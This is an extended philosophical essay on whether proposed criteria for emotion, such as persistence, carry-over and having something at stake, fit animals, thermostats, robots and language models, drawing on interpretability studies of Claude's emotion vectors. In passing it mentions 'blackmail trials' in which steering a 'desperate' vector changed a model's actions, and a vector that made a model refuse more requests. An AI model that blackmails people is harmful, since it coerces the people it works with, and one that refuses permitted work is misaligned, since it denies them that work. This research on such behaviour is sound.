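Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. A person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the vectors mostly follow the sentence.

The researchers then looked for a more lasting signal. They wrote dialogues in which a speaker had one of 15 emotions, sometimes hidden or unrelated to the topic, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the activations. It was right 39 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7 per cent by chance. But on ordinary documents, it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. The researchers found no persistent neural activity that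 encoded the assistant's emotional state, though they accept that their methods may have missed it.

A language model can look back at earlier text instead of carrying a separate state forward, because a mechanism called attention lets each new token draw on every earlier one. When a text mentions a calm friend and later refers to her as "her", the "calm" vector becomes active again. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes the difference between looking back and keeping a persistent state in terms of storage. A model normally keeps two sets of numbers, keys and values, for each earlier token, so its record grows with the text, whereas a separate persistent state would stay the same size.

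Imagine a man who has no moods but rereads his diary before every sentence he speaks. If he wrote on Monday that a friend had insulted him, he may sound hurt all week, and a listener might never guess that he wasn't in a bad mood. But a diary and a mood fade differently. The model fly's agitation drained away with time, whereas a language model can resume a conversation after a month as if no time had passed. What weakens an old message is competition from newer text. In one attention calculation, the share of attention that token *j* receives is

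share of *j* = e^(*s*ⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(*s*ᵢ)

where *s* is a score for how relevant a token is at that moment. Suppose, for illustration, that ten tokens of bad news score 2 each and all other tokens score 0. After 100 other tokens, the news gets 42 per cent of the attention. After 1,000 it gets 7 per cent, and after 10,000 less than 1 per cent. But if a question after 1,000 tokens raises the score of the news to 5, its share jumps to 60 per cent. A leaky integrator that has drained can't refill without a new input of similar size.

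Losing the record of an event also affects people and language models differently. People with severe amnesia can stay sad after they have forgotten the film that saddened them. If somebody deletes bad news from a language model's conversation, along with everything written in response to it, the news stops influencing the model at once. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) notes that the activations also reset when a conversation ends, so a later reminder of the events doesn't bring back the emotional activity that went with them.

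Within a conversation, some of the evidence looks more like a mood. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message saying that a marriage had been going either really well or really badly, followed by an identical description of an anniversary party. The "happy" vector differed between the two versions throughout the shared words, only slightly by the end but strongly just before the reply. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that when models switched from one type of behaviour to another during a conversation, their internal states usually moved less than the full distance between the two types, apparently because earlier behaviour held them back.

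### Whether looking back is persistence

One reason to say no is that the stimulus is still present. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model keeps nothing between calls, and that a chat service makes it appear continuous by sending the conversation again. On this view, the model keeps responding to the bad news because the news is still in its input, just as even the simplest thermostat keeps responding to a room that is still cold.

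The keys and values are kept inside the model to avoid repeating work. If an engineer deleted them, the model could recalculate them from the text and produce the same reply. A defender could still cite them as a lasting internal state, but then a model would have persistent emotions only when its engineers chose to save computing time, which would be strange.

The same choice exists in much simpler machines. An integral thermostat can store a running sum of its errors, or it can log every error and add up the whole log each minute. The workshop robot could likewise store its threat level or calculate it from a list of when each shadow passed, giving less weight to older ones. Each machine would behave the same with either method, and it is hard to see why an emotion should depend on the method. Looking back should therefore count as persistence if it produces the effects of a lasting state.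 It may not produce them in a language model, because the model's use of its record depends on relevance rather than age.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, proposes a test in which researchers would push a system's internal state in one direction for a while, release it, and measure its recovery in situations that don't repeat the original cue. They would compare it with a system that behaves the same way for a different reason. With a language model, they could add the "desperate" vector while the model read a neutral passage, then remove it and set an unrelated task. The passage would be the same as in an unsteered run, so any difference in the model's later choices would have to come from what it had stored while reading. Recalculating the stored numbers without the vector should then remove the difference.

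### Whether anything is reorganized

Goldenberg and Gross accept that the model interprets situations flexibly, as happens in emotion, but deny that its emotion concepts reorganize how it works. In their view, each forward pass has a fixed structure, and attention doesn't narrow, decisions don't speed up, and motivation doesn't change in a lasting way. An emotion vector affects the output in the same way as any other feature of the context.

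They also object that a consistent vector for each emotion doesn't fit the evidence from brain scans, in which fear looks different from one person and occasion to the next. This objection is weaker, because averaging 1,200 stories will produce a single vector however much the stories vary. The mice in Nair's experiments also had a consistent neural signal for aggression, which is little reason to doubt that they were aggressive.

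The claim about forward passes is true, but it doesn't rule out reorganization. The workshop robot runs the same program in every cycle, yet a high threat level changes its thresholds and how fast it learns. A frightened person's brain isn't rewired in the first second either. In a language model, attention scores depend on the activations, so a vector that changes the activations can change which earlier words influence the output. A decision may also take thousands of forward passes. Zare points out that a single pass has no dynamics of its own, but the loop that feeds the model's output back in as its next input does.

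Goldenberg and Gross could still be right that no reorganization occurs, but experiments would have to settle that. The evidence on attention is suggestive. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) could identify the emotional tone of a passage with 86 per cent accuracy just from how a model distributed its attention while reading. Attention was more spread out for anger and excitement, and more concentrated for sadness and disgust. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) found that while a small Llama model replied to a user, emotional words in the user's message got 1.89 times as much attention per token as the other words. This resembles a frightened person's focus on a knife. But the first result could reflect differences in wording between passages, such as angry and sad ones, and the second may arise simply because emotional words are more useful for writing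 a reply. Neither study tested whether adding an emotion vector changed attention to something unrelated.

The time per token has little to do with emotion, but the number of tokens a model uses before settling on an answer might. In *Do bots feel bad?*, the philosopher Williams (2026) discusses an experiment in which Han and colleagues trained a small model to find rewards in a maze and extracted a vector for bad outcomes. Adding that vector made the model express doubt and restart its reasoning on maths problems, lowered its confidence in its answers, and made it refuse more requests. One state therefore changed several processes, on tasks unrelated to the maze. This is the best evidence here of global modulation, although the state slowed decisions, whereas Goldenberg and Gross expect fear to speed them up.

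The evidence on motivation is harder to interpret. In Sofroniew's preference test, the researchers added the "blissful" vector only to the words for certain activities, which may have made those options look better without changing what the model was motivated to do in general. The blackmail trials are more convincing, because the researchers steered the model throughout and its actions changed. Williams has a more specific criterion, that pleasant states should make a system seek more of whatever caused them and unpleasant states should make it seek less. When Ren and colleagues let models end conversations, the models did so more often in the kinds they tended to rate as making them less happy. But the link was much weaker in some models than in others, and models may simply have learned which conversations are inappropriate.

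### Emotion before an unrelated task

In all the steering experiments, researchers inserted the state directly. Generalization across contexts requires an event to cause the state, as shaking did in bees. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, tested this with four fairly small models. They asked each model to imagine a scene that would cause an emotion such as anger, then had it play a card game originally designed for people with brain damage. Two of the four decks pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run because of heavy penalties, while the other two pay $50 and make money overall.

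On average, the imagined scenes made no significant difference to how the models played. In some combinations of model and set-up, anger made them less sensitive to penalties, and early in the game it could make them settle on a few decks too soon. The criterion requires this kind of carry-over, but the effect was unreliable.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models and found that emotional context raised their ratings of how acceptable an action was by up to 1.21 points, or lowered them by up to 1.15. Smaller models shifted more than larger ones, and people showed no such systematic shift. This is more likely because small models are worse at ignoring irrelevant text than because they are more emotional than large models or people, so carry-over is probably not a good measure of emotion. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found only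 small and uneven changes in accuracy when an emotional phrase came before a task.

Almost any text can influence what a language model writes next, so these experiments need a control that bee experiments don't: an equally vivid scene without the anger. The angry scene's effect is evidence of emotion only if the control scene has less effect. Researchers could also check whether the "angry" vector was active during the card game, and whether suppressing it removed the effect.

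### Whose emotion it is

A high threat level in a fly means that the fly itself is in danger, whereas Claude's "afraid" vector can be active because of a user, the assistant or a character in a novel. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate representations for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's, but the model used both sets regardless of who was talking. Williams argues that this counts against treating the vectors as the model's own pleasant or unpleasant states, since believing that somebody is in pain is different from being in pain.

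This is a serious objection to saying that the *model* is afraid, but a weaker one to saying that the assistant, the character the model writes as, is in a functional state of fear. When the assistant is writing, the "desperate" vector changes what it does, and its actions can have real consequences. Similarly, an actor who represented a character's jealousy and then really attacked a colleague would have a state that did much of what jealousy does.

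Zare holds that current models have functional emotions but no emotional character. Character would also require stakes of the system's own, a history that changes it, and a lasting model of itself. A transcript doesn't meet the history requirement, because a system may look up an old insult without having become resentful. These requirements are sensible for traits such as courage or resentment, but too strict for a single emotion. Zare accepts that a simple robot could have emotional states with real stakes but no lasting character.

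The requirement of real stakes is more relevant because it explains what matters to a system. A robot can't ignore an empty battery, but a model can ignore or contradict a sentence saying its battery is low. Zare suggests giving an AI agent a budget that actually runs out and comparing its behaviour with that of an agent that only reads about one. Sofroniew and colleagues describe a related case. During a long programming session, the "desperate" vector became active as the assistant noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. But the researchers didn't steer the vector there, so it may not have caused the decision to work efficiently.

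### Persistence as a mechanism or an effect

In her 2026 essay for The Transmitter, *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares functional emotion with computer memory. People say a laptop remembers a photograph without supposing that the laptop experiences anything, because "memory" can mean just the capacity to store information and use it later. Rust thinks Claude's emotion equivalents can be understood the same way, although a word other than "emotion" might cause less confusion.

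The comparison also helps with persistence. A laptop stores photographs differently from a brain, but it still has memory. Anderson and Adolphs wrote their criteria for animals, whose nervous systems keep a state going through continuing activity or slow chemicals. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the intuition that emotions must persist may not suit language models, which can recall the past when they need it. They are right that a model doesn't need the same mechanism as an animal. But persistence was also supposed to serve a function, such as keeping an animal wary after a predator has left, and a language model can still be tested on whether it does the equivalent.

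If the criterion requires a particular mechanism, an engineer can satisfy it without changing the language model. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes an agent with a few extra numbers, stored outside the model, that represent how pleasant, aroused and in control its state is and that resist sudden change. Unlike agents without these numbers, it responded to events after a delay and recovered gradually. When the designers set the resistance too high, it never recovered during the conversation, even after a reconciliation. It would be odd if those few numbers determined whether the agent had emotions and the billions inside the model were irrelevant.

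If the criterion concerns effects, the model passes easily when the later topic is related to the earlier one. Goldenberg and Gross's example of a threatened crowd supports this reading. They accept that the crowd can have a collective fear if its attention narrows and its decisions speed up for as long as the episode lasts. Each frightened person also has a lasting state, but the collective fear depends partly on what people tell one another, so a record in words can help to sustain an emotion. Researchers still have to show that an upsetting exchange makes a language model more cautious several unrelated tasks later, and that this caution wears off. The card-game experiment came closest to testing this, and on average it found no effect.

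## Whether the criteria are principled or gerrymandered

A criterion for emotion is gerrymandered if someone chose it only because it gives the verdicts they want. A blatant example would be "An emotion lasts, comes in degrees and never occurs in heating systems." Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood inside Claude and suggested that the requirement of persistence may not suit language models. They may be right, but anyone can protect a preferred verdict by changing a requirement whenever it gives an unwanted answer.

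The charge against the real criteria is subtler:

1. Researchers took the criteria from creatures they already believed to have emotions, and picked features that reflexes lack.
2. Nothing else supports the criteria.
3. Criteria with no other support can't settle disputed cases, such as worms and robots.
4. So these criteria can't settle disputed cases.

The conclusion follows from steps 2 and 3. Step 1 matters because a list fitted to dogs and people was bound to give the right answers about them, so a defender can't cite those answers as support.

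### How the lists began

Researchers mostly admit where their lists came from. Anderson and Adolphs introduce each of their four features with a passage from Charles Darwin's 1872 book on emotional expression. The passage for scalability describes a horse whose reaction to an unexpected object ranges from a glance to a violent jump, and the one for persistence describes a man whose heart stays full of hatred. Adolphs and Andler say they searched through examples of "bona fide" emotions and asked what properties these had. In a comment on their paper, Scarantino calls the resulting features platitudes of folk psychology, meaning things everyone already believes about emotions.

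The researchers who proposed these criteria were trying to exclude reflexes, not thermostats. Someone trying to exclude thermostats would hardly have chosen scalability, which a proportional thermostat has, or persistence, which an integral one has. The lists exclude controllers poorly, which suggests that nobody designed them to do so.

Starting from clear cases is also normal in science. Ancient Greek astronomers called anything that wandered against the stars a planet, so they counted the Sun and the Moon but not the Earth. Later astronomers kept the word and changed the list. Scarantino similarly argues that common beliefs about emotion, like those about heavenly bodies, are only a way to pick out what to study, and that scientists needn't preserve them. Adolphs and Andler agree that their list is a starting point that others will revise.

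Astronomers had a good reason to revise their criteria for planets, because they had learned which bodies orbit which, and this explained why planets appear to wander. The lists of emotion features likewise need a reason to group these features together that doesn't depend on which creatures have them.

### Why a lingering state pays

One such reason comes from the study of how animals should make decisions. Nettle and Bateson (2012), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Mood and Its Disorders*, treat emotions as detectors. An animal hears a rustle that might be a predator or might be the wind, and it has to decide how much evidence of danger is enough to make it run. The best threshold is

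threshold = (1 − *p*)/*p* × (*R* + *A*)/(*H* + *M*)

The threshold is how many times more likely a cue must be in danger than in safety before the animal should react to it. The probability of danger is *p*. The animal gains *R* by ignoring a harmless cue and loses *A* through a false alarm. It gains *H* by reacting to a real danger and loses *M* by missing one. If the loss from missing a predator is 19 times the loss from a false alarm, and *R* and *H* both equal *A*, the second fraction, (*R* + *A*)/(*H* + *M*), is 2/20, and the animal should run from very weak cues. Nettle and Bateson call this the smoke detector principle, because a good smoke detector also gives many false alarms and misses very few fires.

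Under the formula, an animal has a reason to remember yesterday's danger if dangers cluster in time. Suppose danger averages 0.5 over the long run, and today's danger is expected to differ from this average by *b* times as much as yesterday's did. If *b* is 0, yesterday's danger does not help predict today's. The table uses four equal payoffs, as Nettle and Bateson do in their illustration.

| How strongly yesterday predicts today (*b*) | Threshold after a quiet day (danger 0.1) | Threshold after a bad day (danger 0.9) |
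|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 0.43 |

Suppose a mouse hears a rustle that is 1.5 times as likely with a predator nearby as without one. If *b* is 0.5, the mouse should run after a bad day and stay put after a quiet one. A mouse with no memory of the previous day would keep its threshold at 1 and run both times. After a quiet day, the chance that the rustle means a predator is only 39 per cent, so running would be wrong 61 per cent of the time and staying put 39 per cent. The lingering effect of the previous day's danger therefore spares the mouse some needless running, and the calculation does not depend on whether we think mice have emotions.

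A bad day can also leave an animal tired or injured, which makes the next missed danger more harmful. If this raises *M* by 40 per cent, the threshold after a bad day falls from 0.43 to 0.36. Nettle and Bateson think an adjustable mood helps most when one period predicts the next moderately well. An animal gains nothing by remembering a period that doesn't predict the next, and if conditions never change, it can keep the same threshold for life.

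Persistence therefore has support that doesn't depend on which animals people favour. But the same reasoning supports integral control, so it gives no grounds for excluding integral thermostats. The stored sum in an integral thermostat is useful because the heat leaking from the house in one minute resembles the leak in the minute before. If the leak varied unpredictably, the stored sum would be a poor guide to how much heat the house needed. A lingering state is useful in both the thermostat and the mouse because their surroundings change slowly.

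The argument also supports a slightly different claim from the criterion, because Nettle and Bateson are explaining moods. They compare an animal that has moods with an imaginary one that has emotions but returns to the same thresholds after every episode. They treat the second animal as worse designed but still as having emotions. On their account, then, effects that carry over into later situations are necessary for a mood but not for an emotion.

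Carry-over between unrelated parts of life has even weaker support. Nettle and Bateson mention that giving captive birds somewhere to hide changed how they responded to signs of poison in their prey. They find this puzzling, since the number of predators generally doesn't predict how many insects are poisonous, and an animal would seem to do better with a separate mood for each. They suggest that physical condition might be the link, because a weak animal copes worse with everything. Starlings without water to bathe in, for instance, become more sensitive to alarm calls, presumably because their flight feathers are in worse condition, which would make it harder to escape.

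This may explain the results in starlings, but it is less convincing for Procenko's bumblebees, which became pessimistic after a simulated predator attack that trapped them under a sponge for only three seconds. In Eldar and colleagues' example, a sunny spring affects many fruit trees, so an animal has reason to carry expectations from one tree to the next. It has no such reason to carry them from a predator to a flower unless the same conditions affect both. So carry-over, the criterion that best excludes ordinary thermostats, has less independent support than persistence, which some thermostats also show. Still, researchers found carry-over in birds and bees before they could explain it, so they didn't invent it to exclude thermostats.

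### Clusters held together by a mechanism

A list of features can also be supported as a whole, if one thing explains why the features occur together. In the philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds, members of a kind share a cluster of properties, none of which is essential, and the kind is real because some mechanism keeps the properties together. Tigers tend to have stripes, four legs and sharp teeth because they inherit their genes from other tigers. A tiger that loses a leg is still a tiger, and having stripes and four legs is not enough to make something a tiger. Boyd called such kinds "homeostatic property clusters", after the biological term for a body's self-regulation.

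The neural integrator that Anderson and Adolphs link to both intensity and persistence could be part of such a mechanism for emotion. Since carry-over depends on persistence, three of the four features would then have a common source. We could therefore predict that changing one would change the others, which we couldn't do with an arbitrary list. For example, a drug that made a shaken bee's state fade twice as fast should also halve the time for which the bee is pessimistic about colours.

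The integrator can't be the whole mechanism, because an integral thermostat has one and its state affects only the boiler. Helpless flies present a similar problem, since their state lasted but didn't carry over when they moved to another box. The mechanism would also have to include the connections through which the state affects other processes. That gives a principled reason to exclude the thermostat, which lacks those connections, and keep animals that have them. But it gives no reason to exclude the workshop robot, whose threat level is an integrator connected to its sensors, learning and choice of aim.

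Adolphs and Andler unify the list differently. They suggest that persistence, generalization and automaticity are all aspects of "semiflexibility", meaning that an emotion has a limited range of inputs that learning can widen, a limited range of outputs and a limited duration. This describes the features neatly but doesn't explain what keeps them together, which Boyd's account requires.

There may also be more than one cluster. Scarantino argues that the everyday category of emotion is too mixed to support interesting generalizations, and proposes separate theories for different kinds of emotion. One might cover intense, brief states that simple appraisals cause in many species, and another might cover milder, longer states that depend on language and occur only in people. Adolphs and Andler reply that intensity and duration vary continuously, so emotions needn't fall into separate groups,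 but they accept that data could reveal such groups. If Scarantino is right, a test that worked well for fear in flies might not work for embarrassment, and whether a robot has "emotions" would be too broad a question to be useful.

### Why a vague boundary can still exclude a thermostat

Many rival criteria fit the clear cases. "Has a state that carries over" and "has a brain" both give the expected answers for dogs and thermostats, but they give different answers for the workshop robot, and looking at more dogs and thermostats won't settle which is right. Bayne and Shea, in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, describe a similar problem with consciousness. Everyday measures such as verbal report and deliberate control of behaviour are hard to apply to infants and people with brain damage, and their validity there is doubtful. So step 3 of the charge is sound as far as it goes, because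 criteria that rest only on clear cases lose their authority in unclear ones.

A criterion can leave some cases undecided without being gerrymandered. Nettle and Bateson give the example of anxiety and depression, whose symptoms vary smoothly across the population, with no gap between the healthy and the ill. The American psychiatric manual then in use required two weeks of symptoms for a diagnosis of depression, a cutoff they call arbitrary. But a person who has been unable to get out of bed for a year is still in a very different condition from one who has had a bad afternoon. In the same way, a criterion for emotion might exclude a thermostat and include a dog but leave a worm undecided.

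A boundary can also be sharp within one species and vague across several. Global workspace theory, a leading theory of consciousness, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to systems such as those for memory, planning and speech. The philosophical essay *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* points out that this broadcast seems to be all or nothing in people, because brain activity either reaches the threshold for it or doesn't. But other animals' brains have systems that resemble the human receiving systems to varying degrees. *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* objects that consciousness might instead depend on a core broadcasting mechanism that each species definitely has or lacks.

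The boundary between emotion and simple feedback control could be natural or conventional. If some animals had integrators connected to many processes and others had none, the boundary would be sharp, and researchers would have discovered it rather than chosen it. If animals had every degree of connection, from one process to thousands, any exact boundary would be a convention, though the two ends of the range would still be far apart.

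### Accepting unwelcome verdicts

A criterion is more likely to be gerrymandered if the researchers who propose it won't accept its unwelcome implications, such as that something simple passes or that a human emotion fails.

Anderson and Adolphs apply their criteria fairly consistently. They accept that flies and worms may have primitive emotion states, which many readers find hard to believe, and they allow for artificial approximations. Adolphs and Andler also say that robots could in principle have emotions. They are slightly more guarded about worms and flies, writing of states that might count as "precursors" to emotions, which leaves open whether the animals have emotions. The bacterium *E. coli* is a harder test. It has a graded internal state that outlasts its trigger, and it approaches food and avoids poison, so it arguably has three of the four features. Anyone who credits the worm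 with an emotion state because of these features has to explain why they don't count in the bacterium.

Adolphs and Andler consider the awe that people feel when listening to music. It may lack several features on their list, and its use for survival is unclear. They are inclined to say that awe may not be an emotion state at all, rather than stretch the list to fit it. This is a drawback, because most people would call awe an emotion, but it also helps their case by removing a counterexample. They had just asked whether any state that everybody agrees is an emotion lacks most of the features. A critic could complain that nothing will ever qualify if they can deny that each candidate is an emotion.

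Publishing the rules for choosing the criteria is another sign of good faith. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (Page, 2026) does this for six operations that any adaptive system supposedly has to perform, such as regulating its level of arousal and judging what is good or bad for it. An operation qualifies only if a system would fail without it, it appears in lineages that evolved independently, evolution has preserved it, and it isn't a combination of simpler operations. Page rejected escape from danger because it combines detecting a harmful thing, locating it, attending to a way out and finding the energy to move, each of which can fail separately. Page also rejected memory, communication and anticipation.

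Amoebae perform all six operations, and Page accepts this. That acceptance is only weak evidence that the criteria are principled, because Page drew up the list of candidates by asking whether an amoeba could do each thing, so amoebae were certain to qualify. A prediction about a case that nobody had considered when drawing up the list would be a better test. Researchers could write down a criterion, give it to engineers who had never seen it used, and commit to accepting the result of applying it to whatever the engineers built.

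Accepting a criterion's awkward implications shows only that someone is sincere, not that the criterion is correct. For example, someone who agreed that cooling kettles have emotions would be consistent but still wrong.

### Dogs, bees and a learning controller

Bateson and colleagues make a direct appeal to consistency in their paper on shaken honeybees. Earlier researchers had found that dogs distressed by being left alone, and rats in stressful housing, judged ambiguous cues pessimistically. Bateson and colleagues argue that it is "logically inconsistent" to treat this bias as confirming anxiety in dogs or rats and refuse to do so in bees. They make no claim about what bees feel. The argument runs:

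- If a pessimistic bias is enough to show that an animal is anxious, it is enough in dogs and in bees.
- It is enough in dogs.
- Shaken bees have the bias.
- So shaken bees are anxious.

Someone who is sure that bees are never anxious can reverse the argument. On this view, shaken bees have the bias but aren't anxious, so the bias isn't enough to show anxiety in any animal, including a dog. Both arguments rely on the same conditional, so logic alone doesn't settle which one to accept. That depends on whether one is more confident that the test works or that bees lack anxiety.

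The backward version of the argument weakens the case for anxiety in dogs less than it seems to. It shows only that a pessimistic bias doesn't establish anxiety by itself. People still have other reasons to think that a dog left alone is anxious. It howls, it scratches at the door, and its brain has much the same structures as an anxious human's.

Someone can also treat the bias as equally good evidence in both animals and still reach different conclusions. Suppose the bias is three times as likely in an anxious animal as in one that isn't anxious. A person who starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the dog is anxious ends with odds of 27 to 1, or 96 per cent. If they start with odds of 1 to 9 for the bee, they end with odds of 1 to 3, or 25 per cent. This is consistent, but they have to defend the starting odds, and "bees are only insects" is a weak defence. Bateson and colleagues are right that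 anyone who accepts the evidence in one species and ignores it in another should explain why.

The learning controller described earlier, which halved the value of every risky action after an alarm, would also show a pessimistic bias. If the bias is enough to attribute emotion to dogs and bees, it is enough for the controller. Melissa Bateson, who worked on the bee study, strengthened this argument a year later in a paper with Nettle. They write that "cognitive bias" is an unfortunate name because the effect requires only that an animal adjust a threshold, which needn't take complex cognition. An engineer can build a controller that adjusts a threshold too.

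Most people would instead conclude that a bias is not enough. That is reasonable, but they must then apply the same standard to bees and dogs, and look for whatever else the animals have. Bateson and colleagues also cite chemical changes they measured in the bees. A defender could require changes in body, behaviour and judgement together, and the controller would fail because it barely has a body.

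### Adding up a package

If no single feature is enough, the obvious remedy is to require several. Adolphs and Andler favour requiring only "most" of the features. This avoids excluding unusual emotions, but it also makes the list very hard to refute.

Suppose a list has seven features. A robot has five of them, and a bee has a different five. If every feature counts equally, both score 71 per cent, and no pass mark can admit the bee and exclude the robot. Now suppose somebody decides that social communication, which the bee has and the robot lacks, is important enough to count double. The bee then scores six points out of eight, or 75 per cent, and the robot scores five, or about 63 per cent. A pass mark of 70 per cent now admits the bee and excludes the robot. Doubling a feature that only the robot has would instead admit the robot and exclude the bee.

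As long as an animal has one feature that a device lacks, some choice of weights will favour the animal. The engineer can then add that feature, and the defender can shift the weight to another, but neither learns anything about bees or robots this way. Someone could also use the same freedom against animals by giving most of the weight to language.

Doctors can use weighted scores without this problem because they can check them against outcomes, such as whether people with high heart disease scores go on to have heart attacks. Emotion states have no such outcome unless researchers can identify some emotions independently. Researchers could ask people to report when they are afraid, see which features best distinguish those moments from calm ones, and weight the features accordingly. Adolphs and Andler mention a similar possibility, a rough characterization of emotion based on what people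 report, which brain data could later refine. But the weights would then depend on conscious feelings, which Adolphs and Andler set aside at the start.

A package of features can also be used without a pass mark. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed that consciousness helps animals with certain kinds of learning, such as linking events separated by a gap in time or reversing a learned rule. The more of these abilities a species has, the stronger the case that it is conscious. The count is evidence of consciousness rather than a definition of it, and it depends on Birch's hypothesis about what consciousness does, which could be false. A list of emotion features would be easier to defend against the charge of gerrymandering if its proponents could say what an emotion contributes to each item.

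### How much detail to include

Every criterion can also be stated in more or less detail, and the level of detail can determine which animals or machines pass. The philosopher Henry Shevlin named this the specificity problem in *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021). Theories of consciousness mostly describe human brains, and no other animal or machine is likely to match a human brain exactly, so anyone applying these theories to them has to decide which details matter.

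Global workspace theory shows how much can depend on how broadly a criterion is stated. de Weerd (2024), in *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness*, notes that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has described consciousness as simply the sharing of information across the brain, but has also called the capacity to report a key feature of a conscious state. The human evidence fits both descriptions. A version of the theory that required verbal report would exclude dogs, while a broad version might cover some machines. *AI and Consciousness* notes that Dehaene and two collaborators argued in 2017 that self-driving cars could be conscious with a few straightforward changes.

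Global modulation has the same problem, because which systems meet the criterion depends on how it is worded. If one state only has to change many processes, an overheating laptop qualifies. If the state has to change perception, learning and choice in ways that suit the event, the laptop fails but a bee might qualify. If noradrenaline has to cause those changes, the bee fails, since insects use octopamine, a related chemical, for much the same job. A frightened person meets all three versions, so studying frightened people more closely won't show which version is the right criterion.

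Birch adds that detailed criteria have good evidence from humans but don't apply to other species, while loose ones apply widely but have little evidence behind them. This resembles Block's dilemma between liberal and chauvinist definitions, except that Birch's concern is how well the evidence supports a criterion.

De Weerd proposes that researchers keep several versions of a criterion and assign a probability to each, instead of looking for the one correct level of detail. Suppose a researcher gives the broad version of global modulation a 20 per cent chance of being right, the middle version 50 per cent, and the version that requires noradrenaline 30 per cent. The laptop, which satisfies only the broad version, then has a 20 per cent chance of meeting the criterion. A bee that satisfies the first two versions has a 70 per cent chance, and a mouse that satisfies all three has a 100 per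 cent chance. Borderline cases get intermediate probabilities, so researchers don't have to treat the boundary as exact. De Weerd concedes that they would still need to work out how to set the probabilities and which theory to trust.

Assigning a probability works better for consciousness than for emotion states. Either there is something it is like to be a bee or there isn't, so it makes sense to be 70 per cent confident that there is. But an engineer can know everything about how a laptop's heat affects its programs, so the 20 per cent can only reflect doubt about which definition is right. If the definition is merely a choice, no definition is right. Boyd's account helps because it makes the definition a factual question. If emotion features really do cluster, experiments can show which details hold the cluster together. Researchers could, for example, replace octopamine with noradrenaline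 in a simulated bee and see whether its states still persisted and carried over. If they did, the criterion could leave out the choice of chemical.

### A history that gives the state its job

Some proposed requirements don't add to the list of features. Adolphs and Andler, for example, require a history that determines what a state is for. They defend this requirement by comparing emotions with sunburn, an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A chemical can leave skin in exactly the same condition as the sun does, but that condition isn't sunburn, because the sun didn't cause it.

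Another reason Adolphs and Andler appeal to history is that only a history can distinguish a state that is working properly from one that has gone wrong. A laboratory rat that freezes at a tone gains nothing from freezing, since no predator is coming and it can't avoid the shock. Adolphs and Andler still call its state fear, because the same state protected its ancestors. The state may now help the experimenter publish a paper, but they say that isn't its function.

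Scarantino objects that Adolphs and Andler use two ideas of function at once. One is what a state does now, which an observer can work out by watching. The other is what the state did in the past that explains why it exists. These can differ, since a state can lose its old use or acquire a new one. If function is what a state does now, a newly formed duplicate of a person has emotions, because it does everything that person does. If function depends on the past, watching behaviour can't reveal what an emotion is for. Adolphs and Andler answer that scientists need both ideas, and that what a state does now is normally a good guide to its history. That is a sensible rule for studying rats, but it doesn't show that the duplicate lacks fear when a lion runs at it.

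A thermostat from a shop meets the history requirement because engineering counts as a history. The requirement excludes only a thermostat that came together by chance, and even that might qualify after controlling a boiler for a while, since Adolphs and Andler think a duplicate person would soon acquire a history. It is odd for a theory of emotion to give the shop-bought thermostat a better claim than the newly formed duplicate person.

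One could tighten the requirement by refusing to count engineering. That would exclude the thermostat, but it would also exclude every designed robot, however sophisticated, and Adolphs and Andler want to allow for those. It would also still admit a thermostat whose programmer used random variation and selection to find its settings. Another option is to require that the state historically served the system itself rather than somebody else. But people bred guard dogs to be aggressive towards strangers for their own benefit, not the dogs', and this is no reason to doubt that a guard dog gets angry.

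### Something at stake

Another difference between the guard dog and the thermostat is that things can go badly for the dog. Man and Damasio (2019) make a related point about machines in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. Engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio ask whose goals these are. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, as living things do.

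Page turns this into a test, on which a system has something at stake only if it must maintain some condition to keep operating. Page calls such a condition constitutive. An animal, for example, stops operating if it can't keep its blood supplied with oxygen. A thermostat fails the test because it keeps working whether or not it holds the room at 20 °C, and its owner can change that target at any time without harming it. Page calls this kind of target stipulated.

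This requirement is hard to dismiss as gerrymandered because it comes from work on what makes organisms self-maintaining, not from a search for ways to exclude heating systems. It also specifies what it means for an event to matter to a system, which the bare functional definition left open. That gap is important because the same threshold formula can govern when a mouse and a burglar alarm react, even though a wrong threshold harms the mouse itself but, in the alarm's case, harms the owner.

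A thermostat that protects its own circuits from frost, as some do on spacecraft, still meets the requirement. Moving the same device from a living room to a spacecraft could take it from having nothing at stake to having a great deal at stake, without changing its wiring or its response to cold.

It also has a strange result for the workshop robot. The robot's need for energy concerns something at stake, because an empty battery would stop it. Its threat level, the state that looks most like fear, doesn't, because shadows have never harmed it. If the robot were moved to a room where the things that cast shadows also crushed robots, its threat level would immediately pass the test. That seems less absurd than it sounds, since having something to be afraid of is part of what makes fear reasonable. But people are often afraid when there is no danger, as a cinema audience can be of a monster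 on screen. A parent's fear for a child can also outweigh any concern for the parent's own survival.

Page's test avoids these cases if it applies to the whole system rather than to each state. The audience and the parent are living things that have to maintain themselves, whatever they fear. But then the workshop robot also passes, because of its battery, and so does any plant. A defender who wants to use the stakes to distinguish fear from the robot's threat level has to connect the stakes to the state itself, and would then have to explain why the audience's fear still counts.
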